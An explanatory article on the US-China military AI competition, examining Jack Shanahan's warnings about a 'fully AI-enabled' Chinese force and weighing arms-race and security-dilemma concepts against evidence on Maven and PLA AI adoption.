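# The US-China military AI race and the fear of an adversary with a fully AI-enabled force

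## What are an AI-enabled force, an arms race and a security dilemma?

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. AI here means software that learns patterns from data and uses them to recognise objects, predict events, write text or choose actions. Since the late 2010s, US defence officials have argued that their country must adopt AI quickly, because otherwise China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) might be built around it while the US military is not. The best-known version of this argument came from Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) set up the JAIC in June 2018 to spread AI across the US military. Testing the argument requires facts about weapons and budgets, as well as clear definitions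 of a few terms that officials and journalists use loosely.

### What AI does in a military

An AI-enabled force is a military that uses AI throughout its work, from intelligence and logistics to planning, targeting and weapons. Most of that work does not involve robots. The US military does much of it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and other data for commanders. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for intelligence analysis. The platform has also expanded into logistics, readiness (whether units are fit to deploy) and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

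Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said in September 2026 that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The figure comes from the official responsible for the system, and it does not show how many of those targets human staff would have found without Maven or how many were the right ones.

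*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a planning tool built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Both this tool and Maven are decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options, including targets, while a person formally decides.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries already automate some close-in defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, because people react too slowly. The Pentagon now wants much more from uncrewed systems. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring US drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), though this does not show that the drones choose their own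 targets. The command is still mostly a plan, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The everyday use of AI in cyber operations is to defend files and networks by scanning them for malicious code. Governments rarely disclose how they use AI to attack.

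### Why "fully AI-enabled" is a matter of degree

No military on earth is fully AI-enabled. The phrase describes an imagined end state, and before it applied to anyone at least the following would have to be true:

- Sensors, depots, repair shops and headquarters all record their data in forms that other systems can read, and somebody keeps the records accurate.
- Networks carry that data to front-line units despite jamming and attack, or the units have enough computing power of their own to cope when the enemy cuts them off.
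- Developers have secure computers on which to train models with classified data, and soldiers have practised with those models long enough to know when to distrust them.
- Commanders have settled which decisions software may make, and have reorganised their staffs around it.
- Weapons, including the old ones that make up most of any arsenal, can act on what the software produces, and there is enough ammunition to go round.

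US officials say the country falls short on several of these. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Stanley said the military was very good at tactical uses of AI, but not at "understanding the entire data architecture" or at connecting its supply chains well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Maven's users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, but they are still a small part of a military with some 1.3 million people on active duty.

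There is no agreed way to add all this up. One could count deployed systems that use AI, or measure research spending, manufacturing capacity or business adoption. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that there is little agreement on which of these matter for strategic advantage, so a careful selection can support almost any conclusion. Counting deployed systems also gives a payroll program the same weight as a targeting network. "Ahead in military AI" therefore means little until the speaker names a function. Stanley describes a force that is well advanced in targeting but backward in supply.

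### Three terms for rivalry

An arms race occurs when two or more rivals build up arms unusually fast, each in response to the other. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979 treated real annual growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent as normal, and growth above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 per cent, as the mark of an arms race. He also required that the pressure to arm come from the rivalry and not from domestic politics. Other scholars use different thresholds, or none. The standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Whether the term fits military AI is disputed.

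Strategic competition is long-term rivalry for advantage that need not involve abnormal or reciprocal arms growth. For example, two powers could spend thirty years courting the same neutral countries with loans, ports and satellite services while their defence budgets grow at an ordinary pace. The US Joint Chiefs define it as a "persistent and long-term struggle" over incompatible interests, one that may never reach armed conflict and leaves room for cooperation, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Joint Chiefs New Strategy Paper on Joint Concept for Competing*. Shanahan preferred the term "strategic competition".

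In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. The standard account, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), uses the British navy as an example. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open in wartime. But a fleet that strong could also raid any coast, stop any rival's trade and cut off its colonies. Other countries therefore had reason to worry even if British ministers meant them no harm.

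A security dilemma can feed an arms race, but each can exist without the other. Frightened states sometimes look for allies instead of buying weapons, and some arms races have other causes. Jervis later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, even though that conflict produced the most famous arms race. Reassurance may slow a rival that arms out of fear, but it may only help one that arms because it wants something that belongs to somebody else. Beijing claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, so American officials cannot assume that China is arming out of fear.

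### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that without a world government, even states that are content with what they have must protect themselves, because nobody can guarantee that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful. The security dilemma is much more severe in some periods than in others, and Jervis attributed much of the difference to whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart.

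Offence has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If the answer is less than a dollar, each response can be smaller than the step that provoked it, and the build-up settles down. The second is whether a state would gain by striking first with its existing forces. If it would, a crisis becomes dangerous even between governments that both prefer peace.

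A greater offensive advantage may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states' welfare follows a U shape. Both do best under a strong defensive advantage, but a strong offensive advantage can leave them better off than a balance between the two. The model is simple, but its result means that even if AI does favour the attacker, that fact alone would not settle how much worse off everyone would be.

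Jervis thought the ability to tell offensive forces from defensive ones mattered even more. A clear difference comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, which a defensive advantage only softens. A state that buys fortresses and fixed guns protects itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and know which weapons to ban. But most weapons can serve both attack and defence. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this too pessimistic and offered mobility as a rough test, since a fort cannot cross a border. But he conceded that anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, had made Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel possible.

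Combining the two variables gives four situations, which Jervis called worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | The most dangerous world: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The security dilemma persists, but both sides can be reasonably safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Little or no dilemma; aggression is possible, but it gives warning | The safest world |

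Europe before 1914 came closest to the most dangerous world because governments misjudged their weapons and believed that attack would win quickly. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been living in the safest world instead.

### Why software is hard to classify

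It is not clear whether AI favours attack or defence. Jervis could not decide in 1978 whether the cheap anti-tank missiles of the 1973 war had restored the advantage to the defender, and cheap drones have reopened a similar argument. His other variable is whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, and software makes this difficult for several reasons.

Satellites can see tanks and missile silos, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attack code does not show up in satellite images. Attack and defense also require much the same skills. A defender needs a program that finds flaws in a network to fix them, and an intruder needs the same program to get in. Likewise, a model that spots aircraft can serve a battery guarding a city or a squadron attacking one.

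A software update can also change a machine's purpose overnight, whereas turning a fortress into an invasion force would take years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the problem of how a country would know that its neighbour could not rapidly convert a large fleet of civilian drones to military use.

Demonstrations are also a less reliable guide to a rival's capabilities than they used to be. Other countries can confirm a nuclear test with seismographs, but claims about AI are much harder to check, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues, partly because the capability is software and developers have a history of hiding how much of the work people were doing. A rival can therefore overestimate an AI system as easily as it can fail to notice one.

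Hardware limits this, because software has to run on something, and a drone with a range of ten kilometres cannot bomb a distant capital however clever its code. Jervis's test of mobility therefore still works on the hardware. The work on hardware-enabled guarantees also proposes a partial solution, in which special chips would let a state prove that it had set up a weapon for defence only. A drone might, for instance, carry a model verifiably trained to refuse offensive missions. This is an idea for future equipment, and it depends on a machine being able to tell offence from defence, which interwar diplomats failed to do. For now, military AI belongs in the top row of the table. It is much less clear which column it belongs in, or which column Washington and Beijing think it belongs in.

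### Military, commercial and general-AI races

People who talk about "the AI race" with China may mean any of three contests, including military and commercial competition. Military competition is about what armed forces can do with AI in war. It depends heavily on adoption, which means putting a technology into regular use across an organisation rather than inventing or buying it. Commercial competition is about customers, and CEPA names revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success.

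The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contest to build the first system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and perhaps then a superintelligence that far exceeds them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats this race as a separate security problem. The collection considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself, and whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power available to more actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the security dilemma as one of the ways the race could make war more likely.

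A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. For example, it might have the world's best chatbot but a navy that cannot get data off its ships. The contests still use much of the same equipment because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile, and suggests that the larger long-term advantages may come from civilian uses, through productivity and growth.

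Military and civilian AI models overlap. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, describes the military and civilian applications of general-purpose systems as nearly indistinguishable. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified AI work off the models of Anthropic, a commercial developer, and was starting to deploy military-tuned versions of frontier models, the most capable kind.

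Advanced chips also have both civilian and military uses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a single large cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Such a cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide, so an outsider can estimate how much computing a country has without learning what it is for.

Official language makes the confusion worse. President Trump ordered a rebrand that gave the Pentagon office that absorbed the JAIC a "super intelligence" name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*), though most of the office's public work concerns tools like Maven, which are far from superintelligence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" alongside Senator Ted Cruz calling for the United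 States to beat China in "the AI race" through innovation. Hegseth was talking about putting AI into military systems, and Cruz about how lightly to regulate private companies. Evidence about one does not carry over to the other. If a Chinese company's new model scores highly on a test, that is very little evidence that the PLA has managed to connect it to a missile battery.

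## What did Jack Shanahan and other US officials say they feared?

At a Pentagon briefing on 30 August 2019, Shanahan told reporters that he did not want a future in which potential adversaries had a "fully AI-enabled force" and the United States did not. The wording comes from press reports of his answers to questions. The phrase does not appear in his opening statement, in JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019).

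In an interview on 12 December, after a lecture at the Naval War College, Shanahan asked what would happen if China had a fully AI-enabled military in 15 years and the United States did not. He saw "an unacceptably high risk of failure" in that scenario, according to the college's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*.

Shanahan made these statements after 2018. The JAIC was founded in June of that year, but he did not become its director until January 2019. In 2018 he was still running Project Maven, and that job explains much of what he said later.

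### Project Maven and the alarm of 2018

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's trial run for machine learning. Its software searched large volumes of drone video for objects of interest and alerted human analysts when it found one. The Maven Smart System that US commanders use today grew out of this work. Shanahan insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", though Breaking Defense (2019) noted that such analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. FedScoop remarked that the project's official name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, weakened his claim.

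Google was one of the contractors. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, according to Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon*. In June the company announced that it would not renew its contract, and current and former Pentagon officials feared disastrous effects. But The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from early 2019 in which a senior Google executive repeated the pledge but appeared to hedge on cutting every tie to the project. Shanahan called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and was glad it had happened before a crisis rather than during one.

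Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense until 2017, was already arguing that the United States needed to mobilise. On 15 March 2018 he helped launch an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said there that most of the advances behind guided weapons in the 1970s and 1980s had come from government laboratories, whereas the AI revolution was happening across private industry. He compared the challenge to the Space Race, suggested a national AI agency, and called China "the pacing competitor", meaning the rival that sets how fast the United States has to move. He also said the task force would not treat the challenge as an arms race with China.

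At the same event, a reporter asked Work about the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who had recently said that the United States was still ahead of China in AI. Work replied that he would never approach any competition by saying "we're ahead", and that Americans should behave as though the two countries were level, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018). His warnings are therefore weak evidence of who was winning, since he would have issued them either way. The same applies to his later warnings, including the "nagging feeling" of "losing ground to our competitors" that he described to FedScoop. At the Pentagon in April 2021, he went further and said that China was severely threatening US technical predominance for the first time since the Second World War, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

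Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired a House hearing on Pentagon AI on 11 December 2018, said she was reading "headline after headline" about the country's "looming defeat", and asked how far behind it was. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, replied, "Right now we are actually ahead," but said the country was in danger of losing its lead. When Stefanik asked how to measure the lead, Porter pointed to talent in American universities, decades of federal research funding, and a private sector that quickly turned research into products. The exchange is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019).

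Porter's measures all concern research and commerce. They do not show whose armed forces had got further in using AI, which Shanahan would worry about the following year. Porter also acknowledged that the technology was fragile. Software trained on internet pictures did worse on drone and satellite imagery, and Berkeley researchers had made an AI system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit by putting tape on it. Chinese engineers were presumably struggling with the same problems.

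The Pentagon's formal response began in June 2018, when Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan (no relation) told the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set up the JAIC and approved a classified AI strategy. The department did not release a public summary of the strategy until 12 February 2019. In it, the department stressed "urgency, scale, and unity of effort", FedScoop reported.

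Despite this urgency, the JAIC was slow to receive money and staff. Two months after its founding, it had a handful of people, no money and no permanent offices. It had nearly 30 staff by December, but most of its funding for the 2019 financial year did not arrive until March. That year's budget was only $90 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The JAIC's first projects included software to predict when helicopters would need repair and tools to help with wildfires and floods. In an earlier article, the Center for Public Integrity called the humanitarian work "PR-friendly" and described the JAIC as partly an attempt to soften opposition among AI engineers.

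### What Shanahan and Esper said in 2019

In his first major statement as director, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) told the Senate in March that China and Russia were making significant military investments in AI that "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". The United States therefore had to adopt AI, he said, to keep its strategic position and "prevail on future battlefields". He was describing the loss of a lead, a milder prospect than facing a fully AI-enabled enemy. He named China only once in the long statement, which was mostly about data, cloud computing, staff and how the JAIC would choose its projects.

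By the August briefing he was speaking more about China, though with qualifications. He said that China's fusion of military and civilian industry "does give them a leg up", and that China had an advantage in speed of adoption and in data. But he did not think that data amounted to military strength, and told reporters that owning it did not prove "an inherent strength in fielding this", according to Business Insider. The data a government can gather from its own society is very different from the drone video that US forces had brought back from Afghanistan and Iraq.

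Judging by that briefing, he worried more about American industry. He said there was a "real risk of not moving as fast as China" unless the government mended its relations with companies and universities. He had asked someone who worked on AI in China whether employees there could force a company out of a military project, as Google's employees had. The man laughed and said, "Not for very long."

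In his opening statement Shanahan also warned against treating AI as magic. He called it "an enabler, much more like electricity than a gadget", a comparison he repeated in December. The comparison fits poorly with the picture of one side having AI and the other not, because electricity spread through armies in thousands of uses at different speeds. Shanahan thought adoption would take generations, and that AI might bring only a "fleeting upper hand" in some areas and a lasting advantage in others.

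Defense Secretary Mark Esper had fewer reservations. On 5 November 2019 he told a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created the year before, that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years", and added, "We have to get there first." He said China believed it could leapfrog current US technology and go straight to the next generation. He also said it was investing in low-cost, long-range uncrewed submarines, and that its arms makers were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous. These statements are from *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

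Esper's historical examples only weakly supported his conclusion. He had served in the 1991 Gulf War, and he used it to show what happens when one side masters a new technology first, but the United States had many other advantages over Iraq. His other example was a Russian attack on Ukrainian battalions in July 2014. Drones appeared overhead, cyberattacks cut communications, and artillery destroyed most of the armoured vehicles within minutes. The Washington Examiner's *Election security, Artificial Intelligence among future threats on Pentagon's radar* (2019) presented this as Russia already using AI, but nothing in Esper's account of the attack involves AI. The attack shows that finding and hitting targets quickly is deadly, and although AI may help an army do that, Russia seems to have done it without AI.

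The claim that the first country to master AI will stay ahead for many years is also in some tension with the claim that China can leapfrog the current leader, because a lead is worth less if latecomers can skip a generation. Work had said in 2018 that he did not think the United States could ever build a two-decade lead, because the technology was available to everyone. Esper repeated his argument about being first at a JAIC symposium in September 2020 (Garamone, *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield*, 2020). In 2023, out of office, he still said that the United States needed to get there first and "then we need to dominate that space" (Semafor, *Ex-Pentagon chief*, 2023).

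Shanahan told the same November conference that future combat would pit algorithms against algorithms, with machines making decisions faster than higher headquarters could process them. He said front-line troops would need the authority to decide for themselves, and that without it "we risk losing the fight".

In his lecture at the Naval War College in December, he said that China's military was "sprinting" to put AI into everything it did. In the interview afterwards, he attributed the risk of failure in his 15-year scenario to "the speed of the fight in the future", for which two decades of war in the Middle East had not prepared US forces. But he also said there that AI was a strategic competition, not an arms race, and that the United States had to speed up its own adoption "regardless of what China does or does not do".

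### The argument in four premises

No official laid the case out formally, but the statements of 2019 add up to something like this:

1. China may, within a decade or two, have a military built around AI.
2. Such a force would beat one without AI, chiefly because it would act faster.
3. If the United States held back, China would carry on anyway.
4. Adopting AI faster therefore lowers the overall risk to the United States, even after allowing for the dangers that come with haste.

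Shanahan offered a Chinese force of this kind as a "what if", not a forecast, and it is easy to accept that China *may* build one. Esper supported the idea largely by citing China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and claims by Chinese arms sellers. How close the PLA has come to building such a force is a separate, factual question. A government can reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster, but how much it should do depends on the likelihood. A 5 per cent chance of facing such a force would justify much less spending, and much less tolerance for untested weapons, than a 60 per cent chance.

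The claim about speed depends on evidence from battle. Even if that claim is right, Shanahan's scenario compares a military that has AI everywhere with one that has none, and nobody in Washington was proposing to have none. The choices were how fast to adopt AI and for which uses. If the US military fielded AI for logistics and intelligence but spent two extra years testing an autonomous weapon, it would get that weapon late, which is a real disadvantage, but it would still have AI in other areas, unlike the force that loses in the scenario.

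The officials offered the least support for the claim about restraint. When Esper complained that Congress had failed to pass a proper budget, he said that adversaries were not slowing down and that the United States must not either. But he was describing what rivals did while the United States was itself trying to speed up, not what they would have done if Washington had held back or offered to do so in exchange for something. Esper also said that militaries around the world would certainly use AI. He was surely right, but it is still uncertain how fast they will adopt it and whether they will let it make decisions to kill.

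The only danger in the 15-year scenario is being slow. A conclusion about overall risk also has to account for weapons that fail or hit the wrong people, machines that escalate a crisis before anyone can stop them, and a Chinese response to the American build-up. Shanahan did talk about ethics and safety in 2019, and said he did not see China or Russia putting the same emphasis on them. But neither he nor Esper tried to show that moving quickly was less dangerous than moving slowly.

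### Why mention China if the answer is the same either way?

Shanahan said the United States should speed up "regardless" of what China does. If so, the prospect of a fully AI-enabled PLA cannot be the reason for speeding up. Yet he called that scenario "the best stark example of why we have to move in this direction".

The JAIC's projects partly resolve the puzzle. Software that predicts helicopter breakdowns, finds people in a flood or automates paperwork is useful whether or not the PLA adopts AI. But the centre's largest project for the 2020 financial year was what Shanahan called AI for manoeuvre and fires, which included target development, swarming systems and shortening the time between spotting a target and shooting at it. The value of attacking a few seconds faster depends a great deal on the enemy. It might decide a war against a PLA that does everything at machine speed, but it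 may be worth very little against insurgents without an air force, and certainly not worth many mistakes.

The argument for military AI "regardless of what China does" is convincing for maintenance but much less so for weapons, where the case depends on the China scenario. Because Shanahan uses "AI" for both, readers can easily mistake evidence that it keeps helicopters flying for evidence that it should pick targets.

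The scenario also gives a reason to hurry, which a general belief that the military will eventually need AI does not. A rival that might be ready in 15 years creates a deadline, and that helps officials ask for money. Many of the obstacles these officials complained about were domestic, such as Google's engineers, late budgets and cautious procurement staff. The officials may have been sincere about China and also found that citing it was the most likely way to overcome those obstacles.

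Shanahan presumably meant "regardless" for American students and officers, but he said it in public, so Chinese officers can read it too. A PLA planner would conclude that Chinese restraint would achieve nothing because the Americans intended to accelerate anyway, which is about the least reassuring message one side can send the other in a security dilemma.

### How the warning has changed since

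In October 2021, two years after Shanahan's scenario, his former colleague Nicolas Chaillan said the contest was already over. Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's software chief, said the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". He blamed slow innovation, long debates about ethics, and companies such as Google that were reluctant to work with the state, according to Insurance Journal's *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021).

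In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (Shanahan, 2023), given to a Senate forum in December 2023, Shanahan, by then retired, "firmly" rejected any notion that the United States had lost the AI race to China. In his experience, the PLA had trouble similar to the US military's in getting AI out of pilot projects and into general use. Four years after warning of a fully AI-enabled PLA, he was still asking the intelligence agencies for studies that would show whether one was on its way. He wanted continuously updated comparisons of the United States with China and Russia, covering money, technology and how each military was reorganising around AI.

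In the same testimony, Shanahan said leaders in both countries were convinced that the other side was rapidly developing AI-enabled systems. He said exaggerated claims and uncertainty about what other militaries had were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion". He feared that both countries would rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe", and he wanted the two governments to talk. He has since joined unofficial meetings with Chinese experts, and CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) lists those meetings among the subjects of a podcast interview.

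But he told the same forum that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". He thought the Pentagon could move quickly and still test properly by putting early versions into exercises and war games, keeping developers, testers and users in constant contact, and being clear about who has the authority to accept which risks. This is a reasonable way to run a software project, but it does not remove the conflict between speed and testing when a thorough test takes a year and a commander believes the enemy will be ready in six months. That commander could also cite the official's warning that "risk aversion leads down a path toward irrelevance" as a reason not to wait.

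By 2025 Shanahan was putting more weight on proof. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) argued that the Pentagon must "prove—not just assume" that autonomous systems will work as intended long before it deploys them. He called for independent teams to attack the systems and look for failures, and proposed a rule of "no first use in combat", meaning that no advanced AI system should be used for the first time in a real fight. In 2019 speed had been his reason for adopting AI, but he now also saw it as a danger, because a system that responds in milliseconds may bypass the slower human checks that normally stop a crisis from escalating by accident. He also told the Pentagon to expect only temporary advantages rather than "autonomy dominance", whereas Esper had spoken of an advantage lasting many, many years.

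His wording has varied a little. In the 2025 paper he described the world's militaries, led by the United States and China, as "racing to fuse AI with autonomy", and he still called for urgency because both China and Russia were developing such weapons. That July he again challenged the "AI arms race" narrative in a conversation CNAS published as *Scaling Laws* (2025). The positions are compatible, since two militaries can hurry without meeting any strict definition of an arms race, but the distinction is easy to miss.

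Current officials do not make such distinctions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). According to Air University, he has also said that "speed wins; speed dominates", ordered monthly measurements of how quickly AI projects reach deployment, and promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Shanahan also wanted speed, but he first wanted to know whether a system worked, which deployment speed does not measure.

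The JAIC no longer exists, and its successor was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The dispute with engineers has also faded, or at least the engineers have less power. Fortune (2026) reported that Google employees were again uneasy in 2026 about their work feeding into military targeting, but that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their influence.

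People without a security clearance still have trouble checking the central claim about China. At a hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned that members had received a classified briefing on "the classified AI race", according to the transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The classified evidence may be stronger or weaker than what officials say in public.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the fear more specifically. In 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the Pentagon's rules were keeping up with the growth of its autonomous-warfare group. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael said the framework "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what an adversary might be able to do and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. One of his examples was a planned interceptor in space that would try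 to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it could release decoys. That is a good reason to let a machine react quickly, but the 90-second limit comes from the missile and would be the same if the Chinese force that launched it had no AI.

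## How close is China to a fully AI-enabled force?

The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and operations in every domain, which is close to what Shanahan meant by a fully AI-enabled force. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the commission that runs the armed forces, has made intelligentized warfare a priority. China plainly wants something like the force Shanahan described, but how much of it exists is harder to establish.

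### What the PLA says it wants

In 2020 Xi summed up the PLA's modernisation in three steps: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. A RAND review of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), explains how each step builds on the last. A military first acquires modern weapons in large numbers, then connects them so they produce data it can share. By then the data far exceeds what staff officers can read, so the PLA wants AI to sort it, speed up decisions and run some of the weapons.

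Part of the doctrine behind this would make sense without AI. The PLA's main theory of victory, system destruction warfare, calls for paralysing a modern military by striking the sensors, networks and headquarters that its forces rely on to work together. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), AI would help find those weak points under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare.

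Much of the PLA writing on AI concerns the kill chain, meaning the steps from spotting a target to striking it and checking the result. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed a system that would work rather like a taxi app. Commanders would post a list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign one to each target and coordinate the strikes. Other PLA writers want swarms of cheap drones that divide targets among themselves.

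China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, also called for AI to support military command. The PLA has goals for 2027, its centenary. Xi wants its modernisation basically complete by 2035 and a "world-class" military by mid-century. Shanahan's 15 years, counted from December 2019, end in December 2034, so his scenario fits the Chinese timetable quite well.

But none of these dates is a deadline for an AI-enabled force. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes the 2027 goals as being able to win a war over Taiwan, counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and deter other countries in the region. The PLA could conceivably meet all three with modest AI, and even extensive AI might not be enough to meet them. The report, which mostly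 covers 2024, also describes the PLA as still developing its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, so the PLA is probably not close to having an AI-enabled force.

### What China has shown in public

At its September 2025 parade in Beijing, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, as The Decoder reported. A parade cannot show how autonomously these machines operate. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said the event would feature intelligentization in three ways: the uncrewed weapons, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for tracking the equipment.

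At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, Chinese firms advertised drones that would accompany fighters and aircraft that would release swarms. The Department of War report described the AI features as either claims about the future or modest tools for narrow jobs. Uncrewed systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate still generally needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. These limits are a reason to discount the sales claims about fully autonomous drones that Esper repeated in 2019.

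More recent demonstrations are more advanced. Chinese footage shows the GJ-11 drone working with a crewed J-20 fighter. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which fly in formation and divide tasks such as scouting several targets. That is a serious technical achievement, but a televised test is much easier than a battle in which an enemy jams the drones' signals and shoots at them.

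The PLA seems to be further along in logistics. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and some are moving towards fully automated ones. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster targeting decisions and machines that cooperate in combat, with no evidence of concrete applications or publicised results.

That last finding is evidence against an imminent AI-enabled PLA, but secrecy weakens it. Chinese newspapers have much more freedom to write about a warehouse that uses AI than about targeting software that works. Some of the difference between logistics and combat may therefore reflect what the censors allow.

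### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records are a better guide than parades because they show what PLA units were prepared to pay for. *Harnessed Lightning*, an October 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers had published in 2020. The PLA seemed most interested in AI for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

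CSET estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. Naval Technology gives the estimate's full range as $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. Even so, only about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 concerned AI or autonomy. These figures describe PLA purchasing before ChatGPT was released, though people still quote them as if they were current.

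*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. By comparison, the Pentagon estimates China's total defence spending in 2024 alone at $304 billion to $377 billion. The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this increase as 16 per cent, which does not match its own figures.

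The $535.5 million is the sum of the prices in a set of public notices, whereas CSET's earlier figure was an estimate for the PLA as a whole. Comparing the two therefore does not show whether the PLA's AI budget has grown or shrunk since 2020, although it would be very surprising if it had not grown.

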